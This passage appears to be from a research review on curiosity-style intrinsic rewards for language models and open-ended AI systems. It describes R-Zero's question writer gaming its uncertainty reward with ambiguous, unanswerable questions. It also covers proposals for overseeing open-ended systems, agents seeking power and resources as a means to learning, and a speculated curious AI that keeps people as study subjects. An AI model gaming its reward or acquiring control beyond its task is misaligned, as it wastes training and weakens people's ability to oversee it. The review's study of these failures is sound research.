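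Other teams also found the bonus hard to control. In *Magistral* (2025), entropy fell when a model trained on maths alone, but with the same bonus weight it rose sharply when the training data also included code. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy spiked after 1,500 steps. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) adds that these bonuses help considerably in robotics and games but bring little gain for language models.

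As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues restrict the entropy bonus in three ways. It counts only tokens that are already plausible under the model, and only the places in a solution where entropy is highest, which are often words like "then" that set the direction of an argument. Its target is the model's starting level of entropy instead of the highest possible level. On five sets of maths problems, scored by the most common of several answers, the restricted bonus averaged 54.6, compared with 49.2 for the plain bonus and 48.7 for no bonus. The target level is the most relevant restriction here because it removes the incentive to add noise without limit.

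The evidence on length is weaker. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, a different entropy-based reward kept solutions growing for more than 1,000 steps, but the task reward was also slightly higher, so the extra length may have been useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a clearer failure in one run, where answers grew from 7,290 tokens to about 8,100, close to the limit, while accuracy fell from 16.6% to 13.9%. But entropy was approaching zero, so the reward seems to have favoured certainty. With other settings, the answers shrank to under 1,400 tokens. Padding is therefore not a reliable sign of surprise-seeking.

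In Dai's and Jiang's experiments, the models only solved maths problems, so the disorder was limited to the text they wrote. A model that controlled a computer and chose its commands almost at random could do real damage, much as the random agent did the most damage in SafeLife. But the model would probably become useless before it did much harm, and its designers would notice.

### Rewarding questions that confuse the solver

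Self-play is a much closer match to action-triggered noise. One copy of a model writes questions, and another learns to answer them. The solver is part of the writer's environment, and the writer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers are harder to predict.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, introduced a well-known system of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The writer proposes a maths question.
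2. The solver answers it several times. Let s be the share of attempts that give the most common answer.
3. The writer receives 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree.
4. Questions with a middling s become training data for the solver, with the most common answer treated as correct.

The question writer's reward is meant to favor questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, but it can also favor questions that have no single answer. For example, the answer to "How many natural numbers are less than 10?" is 9 or 10, depending on whether zero counts. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the writer gets the highest possible reward, even though practice at arithmetic won't resolve the disagreement. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes this reward for capturing only how confused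 the solver is.

Huang and colleagues report that the first three rounds of R-Zero raised the general reasoning score of Qwen3-8B-Base by 3.81 points. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller model over more rounds. They sampled 200 questions from each round and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid. Invalid questions were ambiguous, lacked necessary information, or contradicted themselves. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

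The filter in step 4 made this worse. Only 27.6% of the questions it let through in the fifth round were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one, probably because the filter discards questions that the solver answers the same way nearly every time, and most of those are valid.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the solver on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The first set also contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired for the second. The solver's average maths score was 46.5 after training on the first set and 49.9 after the second.

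The questions also became repetitive. By the fifth round, three types made up 59.5% of sampled questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so the model writing the questions could avoid much of the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. The penalty split the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply "invalid" to flawed questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. If the share u of replies that reject a question is more than half, the writer receives ½ − u, which is negative. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others, and the writer gets no reward for a question that repeats any of them. Here is how the two systems compare with Qwen3-4B-Base:

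| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions, round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49.0% | At least 94.5% |
| Share of the five most common question types, round 5 | 69% | 24% |
| Most common answer correct (valid questions only), round 10 | 2% | 55% |
| Average maths score, round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |

The untrained model scored 46.2, so ten rounds of R-Zero left it worse than before.

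This is the strongest evidence here that a current system produces noise when its reward favours uncertainty. The writer produced the ambiguous questions itself, and they became much rarer once the reward stopped favouring them. However, R-Quest changed the solver's training and the filter as well as the reward. The comparison also has no writer with a reward unrelated to uncertainty, so some of the decline in valid questions under R-Zero might have happened anyway, because nothing in R-Zero encouraged them. Invalid questions also don't explain the whole collapse. By round ten, the solver's most common answer was almost always wrong even on valid questions, so R-Zero was training it on false answers.

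### Letting a computer check the questions

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses programming tasks to avoid ambiguity. In one type of task, the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program to find the output, and the model tries to predict that output. The proposal earns 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate, so a task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. If the model never succeeds, as with an impossible task, the proposal earns nothing.

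Python can confirm that a task has a definite answer, but not that the model can learn anything from it. For example, a program might scramble a number thoroughly and report whether the result is even. The output is fixed and checkable, but a model that can't follow the scrambling will guess correctly about half the time, so proposing the task keeps earning a reward of about 0.5. This resembles Schmidhuber's example of the digits of π. The reward measures difficulty, and it is only an assumption that moderate difficulty leads to learning.

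The system used no human-written problems, yet its average score across maths and coding was 1.8 points above the best earlier models trained without human-written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also report that a version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment". That is a reason to monitor such systems, but it doesn't show that the reward for difficult tasks caused the worrying output.

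*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several solvers. Rewarding disagreement is a fairly good defence against static, but it may work less well here. If every solver answers 9 half the time and 10 half the time, their most common answers could easily differ by chance, and the ambiguous question would still earn a reward.

### Filtering for what people find interesting

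An agent could make measurable progress for a long time on a valid but pointless task, such as adding ever longer columns of figures. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) addresses this by asking a language model which of the tasks an agent could learn next would be interesting, given what it can already do. The agent then concentrates on tasks that are both learnable and interesting. SENSEI applies much the same idea to a robot's camera images.

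*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) points out that what the language model rates as interesting may not match what people find interesting, and that a system may keep producing a narrow range of things. People may not notice either problem if the results are too complicated for them to judge.

Strict filters also have drawbacks. When Li and colleagues made their filter stricter by comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight, the five most common types fell from 30% to 17% of questions in the fourth round, but the solver did worse at maths. They suggest the stricter filter removed harder versions of familiar problems.

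A filter for interestingness has a more basic limitation as a safeguard against disorder, because interesting things can be dangerous. The filter would probably steer an agent away from television static, which few people find interesting, but it might steer the agent toward a new virus.

### Why open-ended systems might be hard to control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended systems are harder to control than systems with a fixed goal because designers influence the results so indirectly. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents want. Biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control. If a designer had set up evolution in the hope of getting a kind and intelligent species, its incentives would not have explicitly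 rewarded either trait.

They don't claim that control is hopeless. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, for example. On the other hand, the people who released cane toads in Australia did great damage to wildlife without solving the problem they had in mind. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether designers can have both creativity and control, and they propose experiments to find out more:

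- Run an open-ended search for a while, split it into several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies drift apart.
- Train a controller to set the incentives of a search so that it produces a specified result.
- Ask a search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall.
- Train agents in a rough simulation and test them in a more accurate one, as a cheap substitute for the real world.

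The third would be especially useful, because most of the experiments with curious agents allowed unlimited crashes.

Sheth and colleagues call a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable for some observer. Novelty means that, for an observer who stops learning today, there will always be a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the system's products predicts later ones better, which is not true of television static. Sheth and colleagues argue from the definition of novelty that it will be hard to anticipate whether the system's future products will be safe.

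That inference is hasty, because a product's safety can be easy to predict even when its details are not. A person who can't guess a chess program's next move can still be sure that the move will be legal and that the program won't cause physical damage. Safety depends at least as much on what a system can affect as on how novel its products are. The definition also assumes an observer who has stopped learning, whereas real overseers could update their expectations as the system runs.

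Sheth and colleagues also argue that open-ended systems lack an explicit objective, which removes one of the usual ways to predict their behaviour. This argument applies better to future systems than to present ones. Amayuelas and colleagues note that well-known discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist still work on problems that people have defined. R-Zero also had an explicit reward, and its failure was fairly predictable from the reward formula.

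Sheth and colleagues propose many safeguards. People could inspect new outputs and decide which ones the system may build on, with lightweight automatic monitors flagging suspicious cases for them. Designers could limit how far each new output departs from known safe ones, cap its complexity, impose fixed rules, or confine risky experiments to simulations. An overseer could evolve alongside the system. Sheth and colleagues did not test any of these safeguards, and Ecoffet and colleagues did not test the ones they proposed.

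Some related ideas have had small tests elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues' Mentee avoided traps in a small maze by leaving exploration to a mentor. R-Quest is a modest test of an overseer that keeps learning. Over ten rounds, its solver's accuracy at telling valid questions from invalid ones rose from 65% to 73%, with both kinds weighted equally. When Li and colleagues froze the judge, the best average maths score over five rounds was 49.9, compared with 51.6 for the full method. But the judge screened for badly written questions, which are much easier to define than harmful inventions.

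Sheth and colleagues also consider the view that safety work can wait because today's open-ended systems are too weak to do much harm. This is reasonable for a system that writes maths problems, but less so for one that runs laboratory experiments or controls other software. Designers could easily connect the same kind of problem-writing system to laboratory experiments or other software.

### Curiosity that grows with capability

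Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, sees the growth of an agent's abilities as a natural result of curiosity, and mostly a welcome one. The programme is a research agenda for agents that seek learning progress while paying for their resources:

total = learning progress − costs of observing, acting, computing and remembering

Csaky argues that an agent can be curious only about what it can sense, understand or affect. Nobody a thousand years ago, for example, was curious about differential topology. An agent whose senses or tools limit what it can learn therefore has a reason to improve them. Suppose a new camera costs 20 units and raises learning progress by 0.5 units per step. Ignoring discounting, the total gain equals the cost after 40 steps. The same calculation could justify more computing power, stronger motors, or help from other people and machines.

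An agent whose only goal is learning may still seek power as a means to it. Unlike an agent that maximises empowerment, it has no use for control that teaches it nothing. Csaky predicts that learning progress and useful control will usually increase together, and that agents will invest in better senses and tools until further improvement is no longer worth the resources. Evidence against these predictions would include agents that predict better without gaining control, or agents that never invest in better senses even when doing so would clearly be worthwhile.

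The objective is limited only by its cost terms, which cover the resources the agent itself uses. If the agent took over a shared camera, the formula would include the electricity but not the inconvenience to everyone else. Csaky wants AI to develop as part of a joint system with people, and suggests that giving it human-like limits could make it easier to understand, but grants that similarity to humans doesn't guarantee safety.

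Csaky also thinks that truly capable agents must learn in the physical world instead of a computer sandbox. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes for risky exploration, so the two proposals conflict when mistakes could do serious harm. The conflict is theoretical for now, because Csaky has not yet run the planned experiments, and they begin in small artificial worlds where an agent must divide a budget between observing, acting and thinking.

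### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk made a more optimistic prediction in 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI to understand the universe. He suggested that a maximally curious AI would want to preserve humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

The theory offers some support for this. People are complicated, keep changing, and would be very hard to replace, so destroying them would close off much possible learning. Orseau and colleagues proved that an ideal agent that seeks information gain avoids inescapable traps, and such an agent might avoid human extinction for a similar reason.

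Whether a curious agent would preserve people depends on the kind of curiosity it has. An agent that maximises surprisal would get far more reward from a screen of static than from human conversation. An agent that seeks compression progress might prefer a machine that encrypts zeros and then reveals the key. Learning progress and information gain both fade as an agent comes to understand something, so an agent that seeks either would have reason to preserve people only while they remained more informative than any other use of the same space and energy.

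Even an agent that always found people interesting might not treat them well. Biologists find fruit flies interesting, and they breed, genetically alter and dissect them. A curious AI could learn a lot from seeing how people react to shortages, isolation or fear, and it might need only a small population for this. It could preserve humanity as a subject of study while taking away most of what people value about their lives.

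It is also hard to give a system the intended kind of curiosity in the first place. R-Zero was meant to produce a model that would seek out challenging questions, but by the fifth round, most of the model's questions had no proper answer.
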